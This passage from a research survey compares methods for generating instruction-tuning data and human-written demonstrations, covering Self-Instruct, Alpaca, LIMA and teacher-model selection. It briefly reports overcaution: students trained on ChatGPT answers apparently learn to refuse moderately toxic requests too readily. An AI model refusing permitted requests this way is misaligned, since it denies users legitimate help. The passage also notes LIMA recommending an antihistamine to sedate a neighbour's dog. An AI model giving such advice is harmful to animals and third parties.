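SFT takes little compute in such pipelines. *mSFT* estimates that it accounted for about 3% of the compute Ai2 used on OLMo 2 after pretraining. Generated text is now also used in pretraining, where its effect is sometimes easier to measure. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that average accuracy on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7 when NVIDIA added generated legal texts to the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Nano.

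Developers who adapt a finished assistant also use generated demonstrations to protect its existing skills. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes trials with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. Training on new tasks lowered its IFEval score from 88.7 to 86.1 and its GSM8K score from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding generated "replay" examples raised the IFEval score to 88.2, but the GSM8K score fell further, to 81.1. The developers changed other training settings between the runs and warn against treating them as a controlled experiment. For the full 120-billion-parameter model, they also added some of the original training data.

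## What the six methods share and where they differ

Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, instruction backtranslation, Self-Align and Magpie all produce a large set of demonstrations from little or no new human writing. They differ mainly in where the instruction and the response in each demonstration come from, and in how they filter out weak demonstrations.

| Method | Seed set | Author of instructions | Author of responses | Filter | Rounds | New human input |
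|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Rules about wording, length and repeats | One | The seed tasks |
| Alpaca | The same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | Simple rules | One | A new prompt |
| Evol-Instruct | 52,000 Alpaca instructions | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Rules, plus ChatGPT's check that the task changed | Four of rewriting, one of training | Six rewriting prompts |
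| Backtranslation | 3,200 human demonstrations | LLaMA | People, mostly on the web | LLaMA's own scores | Two of scoring and training | The seeds and the web text |
| Self-Align | 195 prompts | LLaMA | LLaMA, with principles in its prompt | Removal of unusable answers | Two of training | The prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples |
| Magpie | None | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Quality ratings, reward scores and a check for repeats | One | None |

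The last column counts only what each team added, not the human work behind text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Llama-3-Instruct.

All six are versions of one algorithm:

```
1  pool = seed set
2  repeat until the pool is large enough:
3      x = new instruction, prompted with examples from the pool
4      y = response to x
5      if (x, y) passes the filter, add it to the pool
6  student = base model fine-tuned on the pool
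7  optional: use the student as generator or filter; return to line 2
```

Self-Instruct uses GPT-3 in lines 3, 4 and 6. Alpaca uses a stronger model in lines 3 and 4. In line 3, Evol-Instruct has ChatGPT rewrite an instruction from the pool instead of inventing one. Backtranslation swaps lines 3 and 4, because it starts with a human-written response and generates an instruction to fit it. It also uses line 7 to improve its filter. Self-Align adds principles to the prompt in line 4 and leaves them out in line 6. Magpie leaves line 1 empty and reduces the prompt in line 3 to the marker that opens a user's turn.

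### Where the useful signal comes from

The student's improvement can come from the base model's pretraining, the seed set, a stronger teacher or the selection of examples. Self-training has no stronger teacher, and it adds no facts because the model generates every sentence from its own parameters. It can still help by making the model do by default what it previously did only with a suitable prompt. GPT-3 did far better on research tasks with two worked examples in its prompt than without them, and Self-Instruct training gave it most of that improvement without the examples.

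Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *SELF*, apply the same idea to revision. Their model, Vicuna 7B, drafts an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$, writes feedback $f$ on the draft, and then writes a revised answer $\hat{r}$. The probability of reaching a particular revised answer by this route is

$$\Psi(\hat{r}\mid p) = \sum_{r,f} \tau(r\mid p)\,\tau(f\mid p,r)\,\tau(\hat{r}\mid p,r,f)$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text. Training then moves $\tau(\hat{r}\mid p)$, the probability of writing that answer straight away, towards $\Psi$. Suppose the drafts are right 25% of the time, and revision repairs one wrong draft in ten and spoils none. The revised answers are right 32.5% of the time, and training pulls the model's direct answers towards that figure.

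Selection works when a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In one test, Lu and colleagues' Vicuna model identified 72% of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems, although it could solve only about a quarter of such problems. But it first learned to criticise answers from feedback and revisions that GPT-4 had written, so part of the training signal came from a stronger model.

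The seed set seems to contribute mostly form and range, which is why Humpback still needed its seeds alongside the web data. A teacher contributes better answers, such as those text-davinci-003 wrote for Self-Instruct's tasks. None of the six teams varied all four sources in one experiment, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. In the self-trained cases, most of the ability must come from pretraining, since a few hundred seed tasks contain too little to account for it.

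### What a filter gains and costs

Only 54% of the Self-Instruct examples that Wang and colleagues checked were fully valid. Let $v$ be the valid share of a pool, $b$ the share of valid examples that a filter wrongly rejects, and $a$ the share of invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. The valid share afterwards is

$$v' = \frac{v(1-b)}{v(1-b) + (1-v)a}$$

A filter with $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.3$, applied to 10,000 examples with $v = 0.54$, keeps 4,320 of the 5,400 valid examples and 1,380 of the 4,600 invalid ones. Of the 5,700 examples it keeps, 76% are valid. A stricter filter, with $b = 0.7$ and $a = 0.1$, keeps only 2,080 examples, of which 78% are valid. The stricter filter raises the valid share by two percentage points but keeps over 60% fewer valid examples than the milder one.

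Whether filtering pays depends on how much harm a bad example does. Suppose each valid example adds one unit of benefit and each invalid one subtracts $h$ units. Filtering then helps only if

$$h\,(1-v)(1-a) > v\,b$$

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the benefit lost. The table gives the value of $h$ at which the two are equal. The last two rows are calculated from published figures for real filters.

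| Filter | Valid before | Valid but rejected | Invalid but accepted | Share kept | Valid after | Break-even $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder example | 54% | 20% | 30% | 57% | 76% | 0.34 |
| Stricter example | 54% | 70% | 10% | 21% | 78% | 0.91 |
| Lu and colleagues, maths answers | 30% | 34% | 36% | 45% | 44% | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues, Humpback's $M_1$ | 20% | 56% | 10% | 17% | 52% | 0.16 |

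Humpback's filter probably passed its break-even point of $h = 0.16$. Training on more unfiltered web data brought no improvement, which suggests that the harm from the bad 80% roughly cancelled the benefit of the good 20%. That puts $h$, the harm of a bad example relative to the benefit of a good one, near 0.25.

Lu and colleagues' filter had a smaller effect. It cut about 4,000 answers to 1,800, and the student's accuracy on the GSM8K maths test rose from 26.90% to 27.67%. That is a gain of about ten problems, which could be chance. Lu and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the smaller dataset.

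If the student still learns something from a wrong answer in the right form, as it seemed to in Self-Instruct, then $h$ may be close to zero or negative, and filtering for correctness does harm. Rewriting the bad answers avoids the trade-off because it keeps the tasks.

This calculation treats every valid example as equally useful, which is wrong for a large pool. Self-Instruct's gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions, so discarding good examples from a pool of 50,000 does little harm. A developer can also generate more candidates, and to end up with 10,000 examples would need about 17,500 with the milder filter and 48,000 with the stricter one.

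### AlpaGasus: a sixth of the data

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested data selection on Alpaca's dataset. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of all 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on this subset with Alpaca's settings. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of the 80 needed for the full dataset.

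With GPT-4 as judge, AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four sets of test instructions, at both model sizes. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data. Three people compared the 13B models' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. A model trained on the 39,000 examples that passed a looser threshold of 4.0 beat the model trained on the full data on only two of the four test sets.

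The gains on the other benchmarks were small, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell.

| Training data | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 random examples | 36.93 | 44.98 |
| 9,229 selected examples | 38.78 | 46.12 |
| All 52,002 examples | 40.86 | 47.89 |

On MMLU, choosing good examples recovered less than half of the score lost by using a smaller dataset. The net effect of filtering was therefore to improve open-ended answers but lower MMLU scores.

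The AlpaGasus filter changed the mix of subjects. It kept only 85 of 718 coding examples, when its average rate would have kept about 127. The 7B AlpaGasus had no advantage over Alpaca in coding, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a filter should preserve the balance between categories. Using the same method to cut Dolly, a dataset that Databricks employees wrote by hand, from 15,000 examples to 2,996 improved results, which suggests that human-written datasets contain poor examples too.

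### Is the best model the best teacher?

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model that answered them. They had twenty teacher models from seven families answer 100,000 Magpie instructions, then fine-tuned five small base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. They scored each fine-tuned model by averaging its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard.

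Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. A separate comparison tested seven teachers with mixed instructions and one 4-billion-parameter student. Qwen2.5-72B was the best teacher, at 16.15, and GPT-4 was the worst, at 5.72. The team suspects that the judges disliked GPT-4's shorter answers. But length can't easily explain the whole gap, because GPT-4's student also came last on the length-controlled measure, by 6.63 to 19.20.

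The researchers' own explanation is compatibility: a small model may struggle to learn from text that it finds very improbable. They combine this with quality in a single score,

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{R}{1+\beta L}$$

where $R$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on those answers before training, and $\beta$ is 3. A teacher with $R = 10$ and $L = 0.8$ gets 2.94, and beats one with $R = 11$ and $L = 1$, which gets 2.75. Across the five students, the average rank correlation between CAR and the actual results was 0.889. But the same reward model's score alone reached 0.871, so compatibility added very little to the prediction. Switching to a different reward model lowered the correlation to 0.566, a far bigger effect.

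The study covers general requests, so the question remains open for maths and complex reasoning. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) also found that smaller teachers often suit small students better, although its method still assigned many prompts to Qwen2.5-72B. In *ChartVerse* (2026), which trains models to reason about charts, a student did clearly better with 100,000 examples from a stronger teacher with 235 billion parameters than with 600,000 from one with 30 billion.

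*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten teachers in six languages and trained 240 students. Neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted its score, which combines the quality of its data with its students' performance. Gemma 3 27B came first and Llama 3.1 70B ninth. Within each family, however, the larger model had the higher average, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. A teacher's model family may matter more than its size.

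The most striking reversal concerns agents that work in a computer terminal. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teachers attempt the same tasks and trained students on 8,100 successful attempts from each. The scores below are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per task | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
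|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success to inspecting files before changing them and checking the result afterwards. Claude solved the tasks in fewer steps, so a student had less of this routine to copy. When the team left the relevant inspections out of the training loss, the 32B student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they left out the same number of turns at random. Even when trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek attempts, a 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly better than Claude's student.

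The design puts the strongest teacher at a disadvantage. The team used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, which excludes any that only Claude could solve, and a developer would normally want those most.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar reversal on the CL-bench test. Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, at 27.0, but its student scored 19.7, while a middle-ranked teacher's student scored 22.8. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide on its own to how well its student will do, and training a small student first is a safer way to choose a teacher. The students also learned to reason at about the same length as their teachers.

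### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Line 7 of the algorithm lets the student generate the next round's data. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of what people ask, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learns only from that sample may stop producing such requests, and later rounds cannot recover them. Keeping the original human examples in every round's training set ensures that these requests remain in it.

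Studies of model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety over such rounds, found the same contrast. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. The models got worse from one generation to the next, but keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when generated data replaced the human data, but stayed within a limit when generated data was added to it.

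These experiments used unfiltered text rather than instruction data selected for quality, so we can infer little from them about how many rounds a well-filtered method can run before quality drops. Over three rounds, Lu and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 25.39% to 27.67%, 28.66% and then 29.64%, with smaller gains after the first round. They kept the GPT-4-written examples in the training set throughout, so their method is closer to adding data than to replacing it. Humpback's two rounds carried even less risk, because the second round only reselected from the same human-written passages.

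## LIMA and later comparisons of human-written and generated demonstrations

AlpaGasus improved on Alpaca by discarding five-sixths of its data. Two months earlier, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had instead used 1,000 demonstrations, nearly all written by people, to train a model that beat one trained on Alpaca's 52,000 generated examples. The two datasets differ in much more than who wrote them, so this result is weaker evidence for human-written demonstrations than it seems. Later experiments have produced mixed results.

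### A thousand curated examples

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests, with responses all in the style of a helpful AI assistant. They took highly rated questions, each with its top answer, from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums. They used a program to remove answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand. In the 200 responses they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious,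 and in response they refused at least part of each request and explained why.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on this set to make LIMA, and fine-tuned a second copy on Alpaca's data. Crowdworkers then compared answers to 300 test prompts and could call a tie. They preferred LIMA's answers more often than Alpaca's and, by a smaller margin, more often than text-davinci-003's. GPT-4 made similar choices when given the same instructions. Its choices matched the crowdworkers' 78% of the time, compared with 82% agreement among the crowdworkers themselves.

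Zhou and colleagues also report that LIMA's answer was as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%, with ties included. Bard, a Google chatbot, gave the better answer in the other 42%, and Zhou and colleagues consider it stronger than LIMA.

The test prompts favoured LIMA somewhat. Some researchers wrote training prompts and others wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 test prompts and found that 43 had a training example in a related format.

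The claim that Alpaca has "52 times more data" than LIMA is also misleading. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples, but its responses average about 65 tokens and LIMA's about 685, so it has only about five times as much response text. A reader who likes detailed answers would probably prefer LIMA even if the same person had written both datasets.

In smaller experiments with LLaMA 7B, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it further. Humpback's win rate, by contrast, was still rising at 40,000 examples, perhaps because its web passages kept adding new kinds of text while the extra Stack Exchange examples were more of the same kind.

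### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If that is right, it should matter little whether a person or a model wrote a demonstration, provided the style is suitable.

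One of their own tests supports it. LIMA's training data had no conversations with several turns, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 conversations to the training set, a new version failed on one turn out of 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse, so most of that ability must have been there already. (The researchers graded these turns themselves.)

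Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The chat model generated an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position $t$, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded the rank $\eta_t$ of the chat model's next token among the base model's predictions. If $\eta_t = 1$, both models had the same most probable token.

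Over 1,000 questions, the two models chose the same token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and were most common near the start of a response. In one example, the base model gives the right answer, "Chihuahua", once the response begins "Thank you for asking! The".

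This analysis makes the two models look more alike than they are in use. At every position the base model continues text that the chat model has written, so its own earlier choices never affect its later ones. A few tokens can also decide the whole answer. For example, "cannot" in the first sentence turns help into a refusal, but it counts as only one token out of perhaps two hundred.

Lin and colleagues then tried using a prompt instead of training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed worked examples before the user's question. The example answers first engage with the question, then list the details, and end with a summary and any safety warnings. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

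They tested it on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, with OpenAI's models scoring the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had fine-tuned. So three good examples can match one particular fine-tuning dataset when a language model scores the answers. But the scoring models probably gave higher marks to answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the examples were designed to reproduce.

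The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker when models are tested on a skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the tested task. The task-specific examples led to far better results on GSM8K's maths problems and multi-step reasoning questions. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model could already do the reasoning, and that the examples taught it how to set out an answer to that kind of question.

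A 2023 experiment makes that reply harder to defend. *How Far Can Camels Go?* tested models on GSM8K with eight worked solutions in the prompt, which already showed the format. LLaMA 13B solved 14.5% of the problems before fine-tuning and 40.0% after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning. Style could explain a gain that large only if "style" included working correctly through a problem.

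### The same base model on twelve datasets

Researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington ran that study mainly to compare datasets fairly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of 12 collections and on two mixtures. The first mixture has only human-written data (FLAN v2, the reasoning examples, Dolly and Open Assistant). The second, which produced the first Tülu models, adds Alpaca-GPT4, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca, a set of generated programming examples.

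The table gives a selection of the results. The AlpacaEval column gives the win rate against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as judge. The last column is the plain average of the published scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-bench Hard, HumanEval and TyDi QA, which tests question answering in 11 languages.

| Training data | Author of the responses | Average response (tokens) | AlpacaEval | Average of five benchmarks |
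|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 33.6 |
| FLAN v2 | People, through research datasets | 31 | 3.2 | 35.1 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 13.7 | 33.9 |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 58.1 | 32.6 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0 | 25.2 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9 | 30.4 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1 | 32.5 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Human mixture | People | – | 35.0 | 40.1 |
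| Human and GPT mixture | People and models | – | 56.5 | 42.9 |

In these rows, answer length tracks AlpacaEval results much better than whether people or models wrote the training data. Human-written and generated datasets both appear near the top and the bottom. The researchers found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. They doubt that GPT-4's judgments depend only on token count, but they warn that a judge like GPT-4 can miss differences in ability.

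Open Assistant and Alpaca-GPT4 are the most informative pair to compare, because both consist of general requests with fairly long answers. The model trained on GPT-4's answers scores five points higher on AlpacaEval, but the two models' benchmark averages are practically equal. Both averages are slightly below that of the model before this training, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict for data of this kind.

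The second mixture's lead over the first may partly reflect its size rather than its generated data, since it contains all of the first mixture and is nearly twice as large. About three-quarters of its lead on the five benchmarks comes from HumanEval, which tests the kind of coding task that Code-Alpaca trains models to do.

With LLaMA 65B, the benchmark lead nearly disappears. The human mixture averages 55.6 and the combined mixture 55.7, while on AlpacaEval they score 43.4 and 61.8, respectively. Adding the generated data therefore gave the larger model answers that GPT-4 judged better more often, but did not make it more capable on the benchmarks.

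Eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 instructions, and their preferences also showed a large benefit from the distilled data. In another comparison, GPT-4 ranked a 7B model trained on the combined mixture above the 65B model trained on human data, but the human judges found more of the 65B model's answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the request without significant errors or repetition.

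Safety scores varied with the content of the training data. When prompted for toxic text, LLaMA 13B produced it 82.6% of the time. The figure was 76.9% after training on the human mixture but 5.2% after training on Open Assistant alone, close to the 1.2% for Alpaca-GPT4. Research datasets seldom include requests that should be refused, so the human mixture contained few examples of refusals.

### Alpaca's thousand longest answers

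If length explains much of LIMA's success, then simply selecting the longest responses from Alpaca might work as well. To test this, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared the result with the same model trained on LIMA.

Across five sets of test instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3%. Google's PaLM 2 also favoured the Alpaca-trained model when used as the judge. Selecting answers by length does not test their accuracy, and ChatGPT had scored most of these examples 3.5, below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus required.

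The lead depends on the base model and the test. The middle columns below give win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on 1,000 examples each. For the last column, ChatGPT first criticised and rewrote Alpaca's longest responses.

| Base model | LIMA | Alpaca's longest | Alpaca's longest, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.74 | 3.16 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.76 | 7.13 | 11.74 |
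| Llama-2-13B | 5.64 | 4.80 | 8.44 |

With Llama-2-13B, LIMA was better. On MT-Bench, the two 7B Llama models tied, and LIMA was ahead when Mistral was the base model. The differences between the first two datasets are too small to give either a reliable advantage. This is still a poor result for LIMA, because its data took careful work by hand, while the other set was made by sorting a flawed dataset by length.

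Zhao and colleagues argue that judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain their result. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as theirs, yet models trained on the two datasets wrote answers of similar length on the five test sets. They also forced the models trained on full Alpaca and AlpaGasus to write at least 150 tokens, and both judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. This is a weak control, because a model forced to continue past the end of its answer will probably ramble. In a better control, they asked Mistral models for more or fewer words until the lengths matched, and the preference remained.

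The human test supports a narrower claim because it didn't include a comparison with LIMA. In 425 judgments, people preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time.

LIMA had a clearer advantage on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training on it raised Llama-2-7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while training on Alpaca's longest examples added about one point. Training on the rewritten examples raised the average to 56.4%. Since all these models started with the same knowledge, Zhao and colleagues suggest that good demonstrations help a model use knowledge it already has.

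### Human requests with generated responses

For *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took about 454,000 opening messages from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They discarded the chatbots' replies and had two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, write new ones.

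They compared the results with Magpie data, whose requests are also generated. Llama 3.1 70B wrote this version of the data. GPT-4 scored the student models on MT-Bench, and each figure below is an average of five runs.

| Student | Magpie | Human requests, Llama responses | Human requests, Gemma responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
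| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

These columns differ in teacher and number of examples, so Ma and colleagues ran two closer comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping both the same within each comparison. With Gemma as teacher and 200,000 examples, the model scored 6.50 when trained on human requests and 5.82 when trained on Magpie's. With Llama 405B as teacher and 49,052 examples, the scores were 6.20 and 5.61. For the second comparison, they had kept only the top-scoring ninth of their own data, so selection may account for part of the lead.

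The OLMo 2 student is the exception. Ma and colleagues point out that their data has only single exchanges, while this Magpie set has longer conversations. Consistent with this, OLMo 2 fell behind only on MT-Bench's second turn. This difference in length can't be the full explanation, because the other three students did better on the second turn with Llama's single exchanges than with Magpie's conversations.

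Another of their comparisons suggests that the responses matter more than the requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 when they trained it on the chatbots' original replies, which came from 25 models from 2023, even though a model had picked the best reply to each request. New replies from Llama 405B raised the score to 6.82, a gain of about 2.7 points and roughly four times what human requests added in the closer comparisons. But models wrote both sets of replies, so the gain comes from a better teacher.

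Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, shortened LIMA's instructions and used a program to turn each one into gibberish, leaving the responses unchanged. The program shuffled the words, inserted symbols, and then repeatedly swapped tokens to find a string from which language models could still recover the original. Three base models trained on the gibberish won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of comparisons with their counterparts trained on the readable instructions.

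Polished human wording in the instructions therefore seems to matter little. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, because the gibberish kept the meaning of each LIMA instruction and the students still trained on the same range of tasks, whereas real users' instructions cover different tasks from Magpie's.

### What each comparison holds constant

A comparison of human-written and generated demonstrations could give a false answer because of differences in the base model, prompts, response length, writers, or judges. The table shows how far each experiment controlled these differences. It also includes the rewritten web pages from Nguyen and colleagues' work on backtranslation.

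| Comparison | Base model | Prompts | Response length | Author of responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA and Alpaca (Zhou and colleagues) | Same | Different | Very different | Different | People and GPT-4 |
| Open Assistant and Alpaca-GPT4 (*How Far Can Camels Go?*) | Same | Different | Fairly close | Different | GPT-4 and benchmarks |
| URIAL and Mistral-7B-Instruct (Lin and colleagues) | Same | Different | Not matched | Different | Language models |
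| LIMA and Alpaca's longest (Zhao and colleagues) | Same | Different | Different in training, similar in use | Different | GPT-4, PaLM 2 and benchmarks |
| Human and Magpie requests, same teacher (Ma and colleagues) | Same | Different | Not matched | Same | GPT-4 |
| Readable and scrambled LIMA (Duan and colleagues) | Same | Same meaning | Same | Same | Language model and benchmarks |
| Web pages and rewritten web pages (Nguyen and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different, with one corrected score | Different | Language models |

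Testing whether the author of the responses matters requires keeping the prompts the same and changing only who answers them. Only the experiment in the last row does this. Rewriting the filtered pages raised the ordinary win rate but not the length-controlled one. However, the human version in that experiment was a web page not written to answer the prompt. None of these experiments compares students trained on skilled people's answers with students trained on a model's answers to the same requests.

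Using the same base model within a study makes that comparison fair, but the result may not carry over to another model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fine-tuned two small assistants on the same 4,000 demonstrations, which GPT-5.1 wrote, despite the paper's title. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B won 79.0% of decided comparisons against its original version, while Gemma 3 4B won 50.1% against its own, essentially no improvement.

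### Why generated responses may be easier to learn from

When a student model gives the next token in a demonstration a probability of $p$, the SFT loss pushes up that token's score (its logit) in proportion to $1-p$. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2. Text that resembles the student's own output therefore changes the student only slightly, while unfamiliar text causes larger changes, some of which may disturb unrelated behaviour.

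An observation from OpenAI fits this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code, maths solutions and answers to questions, some sound and some faulty. Several of the models gave incoherent answers. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human text before training reduced the incoherence. A light rewrite keeps most of the content, so the wording of the human text probably caused the problem.

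This evidence concerns a finished assistant trained on text in its own style. A base model is trained mostly on human writing, so ordinary prose should be more familiar to it. Xu and colleagues also found that familiarity added almost nothing to their predictions of which teacher suits a small base model.

A consistent style may matter more for a base model. A single teacher model writes every response in much the same style, so each example reinforces the same habits, whereas style varies from one human writer to another. Zhou and colleagues had to impose a uniform tone by hand, and found in early trials that it generally improved the model. Having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's longest answers may have helped for the same reason, though the rewriting also added detail and structure.

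### What people can add

A teacher model can pass on facts that its student lacks, but it can't supply facts that it never learned. People can supply some of those facts when they answer questions about last week's events, a local custom or an unpublished procedure. Ma and colleagues met this limit when they made a Japanese dataset by translating the English requests and having the two teachers answer in Japanese. The students became much better at following instructions in Japanese, including creative writing and science questions, but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. This was partly because translated requests are seldom about Japan. People in Japan could have written both the questions and the answers.

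The second argument is variety. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, argue that the usual training pushes responses in every kind of conversation towards a single assistant style, although people answer a search query, a friend's remark and a request for an essay differently. They grouped human responses in English and Chinese by language, type of conversation and length, and gave each group equal weight in training. They then added a form of DPO that favours responses within the normal human range for the group. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, one of their two methods had the best overall score for usefulness and naturalness.

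Their results favor ordinary SFT more than their argument does. One of their measures compares a model's responses with human ones in the same setting, and a score of 1 would mean that the two sets are practically indistinguishable. In English, ordinary SFT on the human responses scored highest with all four base models, between 0.91 and 0.95, while ordinary DPO scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The loss of variety therefore seems to come more from preference training, or from demonstrations in a single style, than from SFT itself. Training a model on an assistant's answers to the same prompts would have tested this directly, but the study didn't do so, and its models had only about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

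Human writers also don't share a teacher model's faults. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a teacher model can repeat the same mistake in every relevant example. A model trained on its answers may even exaggerate what it copies. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7% of the time when prompted for it, but the 13B Tülu model, trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, did so 0.1% of the time. The researchers suspect that such models learn to refuse too readily and turn down anything even moderately toxic.

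Human-written data also has gaps. LIMA, which had only 13 training examples about harmful requests, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

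## The Berkeley imitation experiment: which abilities pass from teacher to student

In early 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to come close to OpenAI's models after training on those models' answers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Many people concluded that commercial developers would soon have no advantage over open models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). They trained student models on ChatGPT's answers and measured separately how good the students sounded and how much they got right. The students quickly learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Later work on reasoning has overturned part of their conclusion.

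### Two kinds of imitation data

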